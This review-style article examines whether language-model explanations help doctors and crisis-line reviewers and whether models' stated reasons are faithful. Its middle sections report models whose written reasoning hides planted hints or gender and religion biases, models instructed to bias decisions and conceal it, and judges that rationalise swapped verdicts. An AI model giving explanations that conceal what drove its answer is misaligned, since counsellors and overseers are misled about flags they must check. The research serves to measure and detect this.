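This comparison used diagnoses that doctors had entered in the patients' records, so it does not measure agreement with a model's predictions. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the complaints and the diagnosis and asked it to explain why they matched, so its rationales were reconstructions of reasoning it had no part in. The study included no diagnoses known to be wrong, so it can't show whether the explanations would have made doctors accept those too. The doctors also always saw the explained version first, so they may have agreed less later because they had grown stricter.

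In a further stage, the doctors judged diagnoses that a separate model had predicted from the complaints, again with explanations by GPT-3.5. Only 131 of the 500 predictions matched the diagnosis in the record, yet the doctors accepted between 89% and 97% of them, a higher share than they accepted of the recorded diagnoses. Umerenkov and colleagues suggest that the recorded diagnoses drew on information missing from the complaints, whereas the model's diagnoses had to fit only the complaints. This is plausible, and several diagnoses can be valid hypotheses for one set of complaints. But the doctors never judged the model's diagnoses without explanations, so nobody knows how much the explanations contributed to the acceptance rate.

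The doctors also differed on which explanations contained mistakes. Among the 388 recorded diagnoses that all three accepted, at least two doctors found an error in 5% of the explanations, and at least one found an error in 30%. A researcher with medical training re-examined 40 of the explanations that at least two doctors had flagged and counted 24 cases of invented symptoms, compared with 12 mentioned in the doctors' comments. Invented symptoms should be among the easiest errors to catch, because the reader only has to look back at the complaints. Newer models probably invent fewer symptoms than GPT-3.5 did, but reviewers may also check less often if mistakes are rare.

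*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) found a similar effect on acceptance among 63 surgeons and physicians who made decisions before and after seeing advice. They accepted the advice more when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came with SHAP values or no explanation. They also tended to accept it more when they reported greater trust and satisfaction.

### Rationales compared with bare answers

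*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of rationale. The researchers randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, and each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. The first group worked without a language model. The second saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, the third saw its list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, and the fourth saw one diagnosis with its step-by-step reasoning. Some of the advice was wrong because the researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in place.

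Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without advice (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

The study's own figures on over-reliance give little support to this part of the conclusion. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists accepted the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the short answer. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly by making radiologists more willing to accept correct diagnoses.

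GPT-4 also diagnosed more cases correctly when it reasoned step by step (80%) than when it gave the short answer (75%), which could account for a good part of the 7.2 points. An advantage remained after adjusting for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, but the effect of the reasoning was no longer significant when the analysis included only cases where all the formats were right or all were wrong. With 23 radiologists in one group and 24 in the other, the study is too small to show how much of the benefit came from reading the reasoning.

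The list of five diagnoses did worse than the reasoning, although it was slightly longer. When the list's first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists accepted it in 63% of cases if the explanation was correct and in 80% if the explanation was also wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of options discourages doctors from thinking of others because it looks complete. Radiologists found all the formats about equally helpful, so a satisfaction survey would not have detected the difference.

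In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), rationales helped people catch errors when answering questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Participants who saw explanations from a language model agreed with more correct predictions and recovered from more incorrect ones than those who saw only the prediction. Their accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 55.5% for those who saw explanations by experts, 48.5% for those who saw only the prediction, and 60% for the model itself.

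*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a smaller benefit, which came from cases where the advice was correct. The table compares the three experiments, but their measures differ somewhat because the figure for radiologists who rejected wrong advice includes those who then gave another wrong diagnosis.

| Experiment | Accepted correct advice, bare answer | Accepted correct advice, with rationale | Overcame wrong advice, bare answer | Overcame wrong advice, with rationale |
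|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school questions | 62.5% | 89.2% | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 69.9% | 74.6% | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Radiologists, step-by-step reasoning | 81–90% | 91–94% | 69–75% | 70% |

The law school questions are unusual because, as with the mazes, everything needed to check the answer is on the page. A radiologist can't check a rationale just by reading it, and must still judge whether a shadow on the scan is a tumour.

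In the invented queue of 160 true flags and 980 false ones, adding rationales would lead reviewers to accept about 7 more true flags and 23 more false ones at the rates from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. At the rates from the law school questions, they would accept about 43 more true flags and 196 fewer false ones. Neither result is a forecast for a crisis line, and the increase in accepted false flags rests on a difference that was not statistically significant. But an operator choosing whether to add rationales would need to know which study's participants its own reviewers resemble.

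The effect of an explanation also depends on the reader's expertise. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives figures for what appears to be the same skin disease study that Zewe described. When the model was wrong, laypeople's accuracy fell by 21.1% with a written explanation and by 14.6% with the answer alone, and the explanation often made them more confident in the wrong answer. Primary care physicians' accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations and by 25.8% with the answer alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The explanations brought the physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, which could help them decide when to ask a colleague.

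None of these experiments tested crisis counsellors or social workers, and there seem to be no comparable studies in those jobs. Counsellors, like the physicians, have relevant training. But a child welfare screener who reads a fluent account of why a family is dangerous has nothing like a scan to check it against.

### What citations did to physicians' decisions

A system can make a rationale easier to check by citing its sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a dermatology assistant that searches medical texts before answering. If it rates the passages it finds as insufficient, it searches again, up to three rounds in total. It then answers with links to the passages it used.

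The researchers first tested CORA with five language models. On multiple-choice questions, searching raised the accuracy of the weakest model, Gemma 3, from 76.9% to 85.5%, but GPT-5's accuracy hardly changed, from 92.7% to 93.0%. The gains were larger on open-ended questions based on case reports published after the models' training, where Gemma 3 rose from 37.5% to 60.2% and GPT-5 from 77.1% to 80.5%. These figures cover only the questions for which CORA rated the evidence it found as sufficient, fewer than half of each set.

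The study of physicians used Llama-4 Scout, a model that a clinic could run on its own computers. The participants were 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries, three of them still in specialist training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, which gave 736 decisions. For each question, the physician first chose an answer alone. The physician then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, marked whether each passage supported the answer, and kept or changed the original choice.

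The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and switched away from 23 right ones.

The physicians adopted CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 cases where they were wrong and it was right, a relative AI reliance of 64.3%. They kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 cases where they were right and CORA was wrong, a relative self-reliance of 64.6%. In the other 17 of those 48 cases, they abandoned a right answer. They abandoned 23 right answers in total, so the remaining six must have come from questions that CORA answered correctly.

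Both measures varied greatly with how the physician had rated the citations:

| Physician's rating of the citations | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a citation supported a wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 cases when they thought none did.

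It was still reasonable for physicians to change their minds more readily when they found a citation that seemed to support CORA. Across both columns, CORA was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements where a citation seemed to support it (84%), and in 50 of the 75 where none did (67%).

The physicians would have done better if they had trusted CORA more. They missed 61 chances to correct a wrong answer, including 33 where they saw no supporting citation, while CORA misled them 17 times. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, so always copying it would have been 87.5% accurate. Always accepting the flags in the invented queue would be far less accurate, because six in seven are false.

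### Why the ratings cannot show cause and effect

Chanda and colleagues did not randomise which answers had supporting citations. The physicians rated the support themselves after seeing CORA's answer, so the differences in the table are associations. A physician who was unsure of their own answer might have been more willing to see support in a passage and also more willing to switch. Another who was certain that CORA was wrong might have rejected the passage for that reason. In both cases, the physician's confidence would explain the rating and the decision, even if the citation had no effect.

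The figures for wrong advice also come from only 48 decisions. The 95% interval for relative self-reliance runs from 17% to 53% with a supporting citation and from 79% to 100% without one. The gap is too large to dismiss as chance, but its size is uncertain.

The study also had no group that saw CORA's answer without citations, and none that simply reconsidered each question. The 11.8-point improvement therefore combines the effects of the answer, the citations and a second look. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge all of this. The procedure may also have made physicians more careful than usual, because they had to judge every passage before they could continue. In an ordinary shift, a reviewer might notice that a flag has citations and never open them.

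Chanda and colleagues mention an experiment by Ding and colleagues in which citations increased people's trust in a language model's answers even when the citations were random. The experiment measured the stated trust of non-experts, so it doesn't show that citations would change a clinician's decision.

The most likely problem for a trained reviewer is a cited passage that is on the right subject but does not establish the claim. For a dermatologist, this could be a textbook paragraph that describes the right disease but doesn't cover the choice between two treatments. On a helpline, the citation would usually be a quotation from the chat. A rationale might state that the texter is preparing to die and quote "I gave my pills to my sister". The quotation is genuine and concerns the means of suicide, but it is evidence that the texter was taking a precaution.

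Chanda and colleagues propose separating these effects with an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them, or only match the topic, or with no passages at all. A crisis line could do the same with past chats by randomly assigning the quotation that appears beside each flag. It could also test whether counsellors do better when the quotation includes the surrounding words, since "because I didn't trust myself" shows why the texter gave the pills away.

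## Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

In a self-explanation, a language model gives reasons for its own prediction. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that the model generates these reasons by the same process as the prediction, with no extra information about how it reached that prediction.

Training does little to make a model's stated reasons match its real ones. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, note that models first learn about the outside world from text, and that the usual later stages of training never reward them for predicting their own behaviour in a separate conversation. People who rate explanations during training can't see what produced an answer, so they can reward an explanation for being clear and sensible but not for being faithful.

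A model's stated reasons may still be its real ones, and researchers have four main ways to check. They could try all four on this invented helpline message: "I gave my pills to my sister last night because I didn't trust myself. Today is a bit better." The model flags the message as high risk, and its stated reason is that the texter is giving away possessions.

### Adding a cue

The operator runs the message again with one extra line: "An experienced supervisor thinks this texter is at low risk." Suppose the answer changes to low risk, and the new explanation is that the texter has handed over the pills and feels better. Both facts are sensible reasons for less concern, but they were also in the message the first time, when the model answered "high risk". The explanation doesn't mention the supervisor's opinion, which is the only thing that was added.

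This matters even if the supervisor is right, because a counsellor who already knows the supervisor's view would take the model's answer as a second opinion when it mostly repeats that view.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes earlier tests of whether models' written reasoning mentions the cues that change their answers. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that planted cues, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, shifted models' answers without appearing in their written reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. When a hint changed the answer to a multiple-choice question, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length is not evidence that a model has disclosed what influenced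 its answer.

Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Written hints changed the answer to the suggested one in 10,276 runs, about a third of the total. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning as openly relying on the hint in 69.7% of these runs. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size.

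DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its score in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. To explain the gap, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the two studies judged acknowledgement differently. The judging method can change the score greatly. Young also scored the same responses by a second method, which counted any response containing certain key phrases as an acknowledgement and sent only the rest to a panel of three models.

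| Hint | Acknowledged, Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, key phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

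Nearly all the responses that followed the professor seem to have mentioned the professor, but only about half gave the professor's view as a reason for the answer. In the others, the model may have mentioned the view and then produced an argument that happened to reach the same conclusion. A counsellor who read such an explanation would know that the model had been given the supervisor's opinion, but not that the opinion had determined the answer.

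The counsellor may not see even that much, because many products show only the final answer. In a rougher count based on keywords, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing something they recognise. The gap could also arise because the prompt told models to select exactly one answer, and a short answer leaves out most of the working, whatever the working contains. Either way, an operator that wants counsellors to notice such influences would have to show them more than the final answer.

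The test finds only the cues that somebody thinks to plant. It also counts only changed answers, so it misses a cue that strengthens an answer the model would have given anyway. If the model's explanation leaves out a cue that did change the answer, the reasons it gives may still be true. The model may have needed both the supervisor's opinion and the handed-over pills to arrive at "low risk". The operator can find out whether the pills mattered only by changing what the message says about them.

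### Changing a concept

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's explanations cite the parts of a question that affect its answers. A second language model lists the concepts in the question, such as a person's gender or symptoms, and writes versions that change or remove one of them. The researchers run the original and each new version 50 times, because a model's answer to the same question can vary between runs. They then compare how much each concept affects the answers with how often the explanations present it as a reason.

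If p is the share of runs that give each answer to the original text and q is the share after the change, the effect of the change is

$$\text{effect} = \sum_{y} q(y)\,\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

where y runs over the possible answers. The effect is zero if the shares stay the same, and it grows as they move apart. Suppose the helpline's record gives the texter as a 17-year-old girl, and the model answers "high risk" in 80% of runs and "low risk" in the rest. These are invented results for three changes:

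| Change | "High risk" after the change | Effect | Explanations that cite the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The texter is a boy | 50% | 0.22 | 0% |
| No mention of giving the pills away | 60% | 0.10 | 95% |
| No mention of feeling better | 85% | 0.01 | 40% |

Matton and colleagues define faithfulness as the correlation between the last two columns. It would be 1 if the explanations cited concepts in line with their effects, and about zero if the two were unrelated. Here it is −0.47, because the explanations never cite the concept with the largest effect. With only three concepts, changing one figure could shift the correlation a lot, so the researchers fit a statistical model that pools information from all their questions.

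In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman applying for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of runs. When the researchers swapped the applicants' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other applicant, who was now the woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never mentioned gender.

On 30 questions from medical licensing exams, faithfulness was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the explanations were only slightly better than random lists of facts. With so few questions, the 90% intervals for the two newer models run from just above zero to about 0.6, which is too wide to establish which model is the most faithful.

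One question asked for the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman with signs of an eating disorder who had collapsed and was refusing fluids and meals. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answers more than any other concept (an effect of 0.32), but the explanations never mentioned it. Nearly all of them cited her vital signs (0.07) and her refusal of treatment (0.10). A clinician who used such an explanation to decide which facts to double-check would overlook her mental state.

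A single score can also fail to show what a model's explanations leave out. On a separate set of questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 had the highest faithfulness (0.75, against 0.56 for GPT-4o and 0.62 for Claude), but its explanations left out the influence of social bias more often than GPT-4o's did. GPT-4o's explanations more often left out the influence of caution. When asked which of two bake-sale volunteers was incompetent, GPT-4o declined to choose and gave the question's ambiguity as its reason. When the researchers deleted the fact that one man was rich and the other poor, GPT-4o often chose, though the question was just as ambiguous.

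The measure ignores whether a concept raised or lowered the model's risk estimate. If giving the pills away lowered the estimate but the explanation listed it as a warning sign, the measure would still count a match, because the concept had an effect and the explanation cited it. The method also has trouble with facts that tend to occur together, much as the completeness test does when a texter mentions a plan twice.

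In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on seven newer models, which decided on job applications, loans and university admissions. A language model proposed concepts that might affect the decisions, and the researchers compared decisions on paired versions of each application. They reported a concept if it shifted decisions significantly and the models' reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

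In the hiring task, five of the seven models favoured women without citing gender. For loans, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where the decision changed. In one pair with identical finances, the model treated the applicant's debts relative to income as an insurmountable concern when it rejected the loan, and as outweighed by creditworthiness when it approved it. In the helpline example, the handed-over pills likewise supported both answers. When a reason fits either answer, a reviewer can learn very little from it about why the model chose one of them.

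Effects of this size would decide only a few cases in a hundred, but reviewers could not tell which ones. Arcuschin and colleagues also tested whether their method could find known biases. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise certain applicants and not to mention this in its reasoning. The method found 34 of these 40 biases.

However, its rule for what counts as a mention is broad. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned an applicant's background only to call it irrelevant to the loan, and the rule counts this as citing it. An explanation that wrongly denied an influence would therefore pass. The method can also miss concepts that the proposing model doesn't list, and an edited application may differ from the original in unintended ways. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed concepts for this kind of reason.

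### Asking what would reverse the answer

A counsellor might ask the model directly, "What is the smallest change to this message that would make it low risk?" Suppose the model proposes deleting "because I didn't trust myself". The operator deletes those words and runs the message in a new conversation, so that the earlier answer can't influence the new one. If the answer is still "high risk", the model's claim about itself was wrong.

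In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families could edit a text to reverse their own judgement of it. The models judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another. Larger models were much better at making these edits. For film reviews, the share of edits that worked rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest, and from 12% to 87% for Qwen. Each doubling in size went with an increase of about 12 percentage points.

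A high success rate may not mean much, because the model could replace the whole helpline message with "Had a lovely day, thanks", which would reverse the answer without revealing anything about the original flag. Kalyvas and colleagues therefore also measured how similar the edited text was to the original, and found that most edits were fairly close. But a small edit can greatly change the meaning. Turning "didn't trust myself" into "did trust myself" changes one word and removes the most worrying part of the message.

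Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by using cases with only a few facts, so that they could work out the smallest change that would reverse each answer. In one task, models predicted heart disease for 1,936 invented patients from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. When the researchers asked only for a change that would reverse the prediction, OpenAI's o3 always supplied one that worked. On average, though, its change exceeded the smallest one needed by half the distance between the two most different patients in the set. It could change nearly every fact about a patient who was close to the threshold.

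When the researchers asked for the smallest change, o3 overcorrected, suggesting changes so small that only about 40% of them reversed the answer. It found the true smallest change for 17.5% of the heart disease cases. The other six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also could not reliably suggest changes that were small but still large enough to reverse the answer.

Reasoning samples from a version of DeepSeek-R1 suggest why. In 30 samples, the reasoning carefully worked out which change was smallest, but it treated the task as a puzzle about some other system and never considered how the model itself would respond. Telling the model to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%. These results fit the argument that training gives models no incentive to learn about themselves.

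Success on this test is also weaker evidence than failure. If deleting "because I didn't trust myself" produces "low risk", those words matter to the answer, but deleting "pills" might have had the same effect. Common sense also suggests that a message without the self-distrust would score lower, so the model could predict this correctly without any access to its own workings. Simulatability, which is whether explanations let a person predict a model's answers to other cases, is a separate matter.

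Kalyvas and colleagues also found that explanations can look more human without being more faithful. One prompt had the model list the words behind its judgement and then edit only those. In 15 of 20 settings, its edits matched the evidence people had marked better than those from the other two prompts. The researchers conclude that this prompt lowers faithfulness, but their figures are more mixed. Its edits reversed the answer more often than the plain prompt's in 11 settings and less often in nine, including both tasks for each of the three largest Qwen models. An operator who chose a prompt because its explanations sounded more clinical could end up with less faithful ones.

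### Comparing the stated reasons with SHAP values

The operator can also calculate SHAP values for the message and compare them with the model's stated reasons. In the invented example, "pills" has the largest SHAP value, but the model's explanation is that the texter is giving away possessions, so the two seem to conflict.

AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* for three financial predictions: whether a company would go bankrupt, whether a borrower would repay a loan, and whether a finance worker's licence would lapse. They asked four small models whether each numerical input would have a positive, negative or neutral impact on the prediction. They then calculated SHAP values for 250 cases per task and checked whether each input's SHAP value tended to rise or fall as the input increased.

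The best model, Gemma 2 9B, matched the SHAP direction for 57.2% of inputs on average when the researchers also asked it for a brief explanation, and for 50% when they didn't. The worst, Qwen 2.5 7B, matched it for 29.4% with an explanation. Guessing at random among three options would give 33%, but that may be too low a baseline. If most SHAP directions were positive, a model could score much higher by answering "positive" every time.

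The question may have caused some of the mismatch. The researchers asked what impact an input would have "on the classification task", without showing the model a case or one of its own predictions. A model could reasonably answer that more cash makes a company less likely to go bankrupt, even if its own predictions used cash in the opposite way. AlMarri and colleagues similarly suspect that the answers reflect the usual associations of names such as "cash" or "profit", and they propose testing this by replacing the names with neutral labels.

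SHAP is not a reliable standard for checking a model's stated reasons either, since its shares depend on the baseline and on how the tool fills in missing inputs. AlMarri and colleagues estimated the shares from only four random orders of the inputs to limit the number of model runs. They also labelled an input neutral if its shares had almost no correlation with its values. An input with a U-shaped effect, where both low and high values raise the risk, could get that label even if it strongly affected the model's output.

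A mismatch therefore doesn't show which account is wrong. In the helpline example, it may come only from how SHAP divides the text. If SHAP treated "gave my pills to my sister" as one input, that phrase might get the largest share, and the two accounts would agree. Even then, the model could be treating a precaution as a warning sign. A mismatch is most useful as a reason to change the message and run the model again.

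### Reasons that follow the verdict

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, looked for explanations that only justify a verdict already reached. They studied the use of models as judges, a common way to grade other models' work. Five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters compared two summaries of a document and said which was better and why. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same content. The researchers labelled one as the work of a language model and the other as that of an older kind of software.

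In the most revealing condition, the judges gave a verdict while the labels were swapped, and the researchers then showed them the correct labels. The judges changed their verdicts in 76–85% of cases, even though the summaries were the same. The rate was still 76–82% when the judges first assessed accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Any merits a judge cited for its new choice were already there when it preferred the other summary.

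The rate fell to 5–22% under a stricter procedure. The judge first wrote notes on each criterion with quotations from the texts, could not edit them, and had to base its scores and verdict on the notes alone. On a helpline, the model would have to quote "because I didn't trust myself" and "Today is a bit better" before it gave any rating. This would make it harder for a supervisor's opinion to determine which parts of the message count as evidence, though the opinion could still affect how the model weighs them.

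These figures need some caution because Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Models also sometimes change an answer just because they are asked again, so a fair comparison would include repeating the question without changing the labels. The strict procedure made ties more common, which could explain part of the result, since a judge that calls everything a tie has no preference to revise. But ties can't explain all of it, because judges that assessed the four criteria also declared many ties when they saw no labels.

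The researchers also report that explanations changed heavily when wrong labels appeared, even if the verdict stayed the same. They put the average difference between the old and new explanations at 0.75 to 0.81. This would be direct evidence of rationalisation, but the figure is hard to believe, because two unrelated texts would normally score about 0.5 on the same scale.

### Testing a model that flags people

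Some mental health research uses the word "faithfulness" differently, to mean that an explanation matches clinical reasoning. *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* (2025) describes a way to measure this match, symptom by symptom, in language models' explanations of signs of depression in social media posts. As with the risk-factor categories that Munz and colleagues tested, a good match doesn't show what produced the model's answer.

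Of the four tests, those on medical exam questions, loan applications and invented heart patients are the closest to a real risk flag. None of these studies used crisis chats or child welfare reports. Their newest models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and models differ too much to safely assume that a later one will behave like any of them.

An operator can run the concept test on its own system without involving counsellors or texters. It could take 1,000 past chats, switch the gender in each record and run both versions. Suppose the model rates 45 chats as high risk only when the record lists the texter as a girl, and 15 only when it lists a boy. The difference is 3 percentage points, and an imbalance this large would very rarely happen by chance. Staff could then read the explanations for those 60 chats to see how many mention gender. If few do, the operator could remove gender from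 what the model receives, although the texter's words may still reveal it.

The result would describe the system as a whole. For a single flag, the software could rerun the message several times with the gender switched and alert the counsellor if the answer usually changes. The extra runs would take little computing time, and the counsellor would learn something that the model's own explanation might leave out.

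## Whether explanations help predict what a model will do

A self-explanation that leaves out one influence can still help people predict what the model will do. Suppose the helpline model's explanation for a flag is that the texter has pills in the house. A counsellor might correctly expect the model to flag the next texter who has pills in the house, even if gender also affects some of its answers. Simulatability tests measure how well people make such predictions.

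In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that a model's self-explanations contain information that helps predict what it will do. They argue that tests with planted cues stop working as models improve, because better models follow the cues less often. That conclusion may be premature, since the models in Young's study still followed written hints in about a third of runs. But a test based on prediction has the advantage of not requiring the model to make a mistake.

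### Measuring the gain

In this test, a model reads a short description of a person, answers a yes-or-no question such as whether the person has heart disease, and explains its answer. The researchers then pick a second person from the same dataset who differs from the first in at most two characteristics. Another model, the observer, predicts what the first model will answer about the second person. The observer always sees the first description and answer, and predicts once without the explanation and once with it.

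Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If the observer's accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanations have fixed 9 of the 30 wrong predictions in every 100, so NSG is 30%. An NSG of 100% means the observer predicts every answer correctly, and a negative NSG means the explanations made the observer's predictions worse. NSG becomes unstable when the observer already does well without explanations. At a starting accuracy of 95%, a chance difference of two points in accuracy would change NSG by 40 points.

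Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, using five observer models and 7,000 pairs of cases. The pairs came from seven datasets covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing, and moral dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit. Explanations raised the observers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model, and NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Average NSG across the models was highest for diabetes (42.8%) and lowest for the moral dilemmas (6.0%). For some combinations of model and dataset, the explanations had no detectable benefit or made predictions worse.

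Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because a model that gives different answers to the same question can't be perfectly predictable. The researchers ran the questions repeatedly on two models to estimate the highest NSG each could reach. Qwen3-32B reached 35.6% out of a possible 77.8%, and Gemma 3 27B reached 34.9% out of a possible 91.0%. Randomness therefore explains only a small part of the gap.

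Mayne also led the 2025 study in which models were poor at naming the smallest change that would reverse their own answers. The two results are compatible because naming the smallest change requires locating the model's threshold exactly, while an observer can often predict the next answer from a rough idea of which facts matter.

### How much of this is self-knowledge?

An explanation might help the observer just by listing sensible reasons for the answer, whichever model wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows NSG for the three best models in each family.

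| Model family | Model's own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Explanations from another model produced 88–95% of the gain, so most of the benefit comes from reasons that any capable model would give for the same answer. If the observer starts at 70% accuracy, the largest difference in the table, for GPT-5, is about 1.3 more correct predictions in 100.

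The small advantage of a model's own explanations still appears to be real. It was statistically significant in all five families, including Gemma 3, whose models do no private reasoning that they could later draw on. This is some evidence that a model has extra information about how it made a prediction.

### Useful on average, wrong about the case in hand

In one of the moral dilemmas, a vehicle would kill four men if it continued straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. An observer who believed the stated principle would have wrongly predicted that the model would continue straight on in the second case too.

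Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five observers to the wrong prediction. This happened in 5.8–8.8% of cases for the proprietary models and in up to 15.1% for the smallest open ones. These figures may include some cases that the observers would have got wrong without the explanation.

A model can have a high average gain even if some of its explanations are false. Suppose a helpline model follows its stated rule, "high risk if the texter has the means at hand", for 90 of every 100 texters. For the other 10, it decides by gender and gives the opposite answer to the rule's, but its explanation is still the rule. An observer who trusts the rule predicts 90 answers correctly. If the observer would have predicted 70 correctly without it, NSG is 67%, higher than for any model in the study. But the counsellor has no way of knowing which 10 explanations are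 false.

This also explains why NSG can miss the omissions that the concept tests detect. If gender rarely changes the answer, an explanation that never mentions it leads the observer to make very few extra wrong predictions. In the income dataset, highly misleading explanations were more common when a person's education or occupation was changed, while changes to sex, race or age made no clear difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts, and were not hiding social bias. But averages can't rule out that gender decided a particular answer, and the researchers warn that an average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

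### The same test with people

All the observers in that study were models, and people seem to benefit much less from explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no general knowledge questions. The participants saw GPT-4's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without its explanation and then with it.

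The participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5%. With 700 predictions in each phase, the increase could easily be due to chance, and practice could account for some of it. But their average confidence that they understood the model rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

Models that made the same kind of prediction improved by about 15 or 30 percentage points, depending on the model. On questions that people also judged, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. An explanation may therefore not help a counsellor in the same way that it helps an observer model.

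The participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when people found a criterion in them and applied it correctly to the next question. Other people relied on a detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth use this example to illustrate how a persuasive explanation can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

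Predicting the model's output accurately would help a counsellor only indirectly, because the counsellor needs to know whether a particular flag is right. It would help by making repeated errors easier to recognise. For example, a counsellor who realises that the model treats texters giving their pills to someone else as a warning sign can expect false flags whenever a texter takes that precaution.

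### Explanations of right and wrong answers

An explanation could also help if it looked different when the answer was wrong. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, found such differences by comparing DeepSeek-R1's explanations with a simple outside model. The tasks were to sort news articles by topic, film reviews by sentiment and short descriptions by category.

For each text, Patil used a linear classifier to find up to five words that most strongly supported a label and up to five that contradicted it. He then counted how many of them appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanation. These are the average shares with logistic regression as the outside model:

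| Task | Supporting words mentioned, right / wrong answers | Contradicting words mentioned, right / wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | 51.5% / 30.2% | 12.0% / 21.1% |
| News topics | 53.4% / 47.2% | 15.4% / 24.7% |
| Film reviews | 27.7% / 21.2% | 13.0% / 19.8% |

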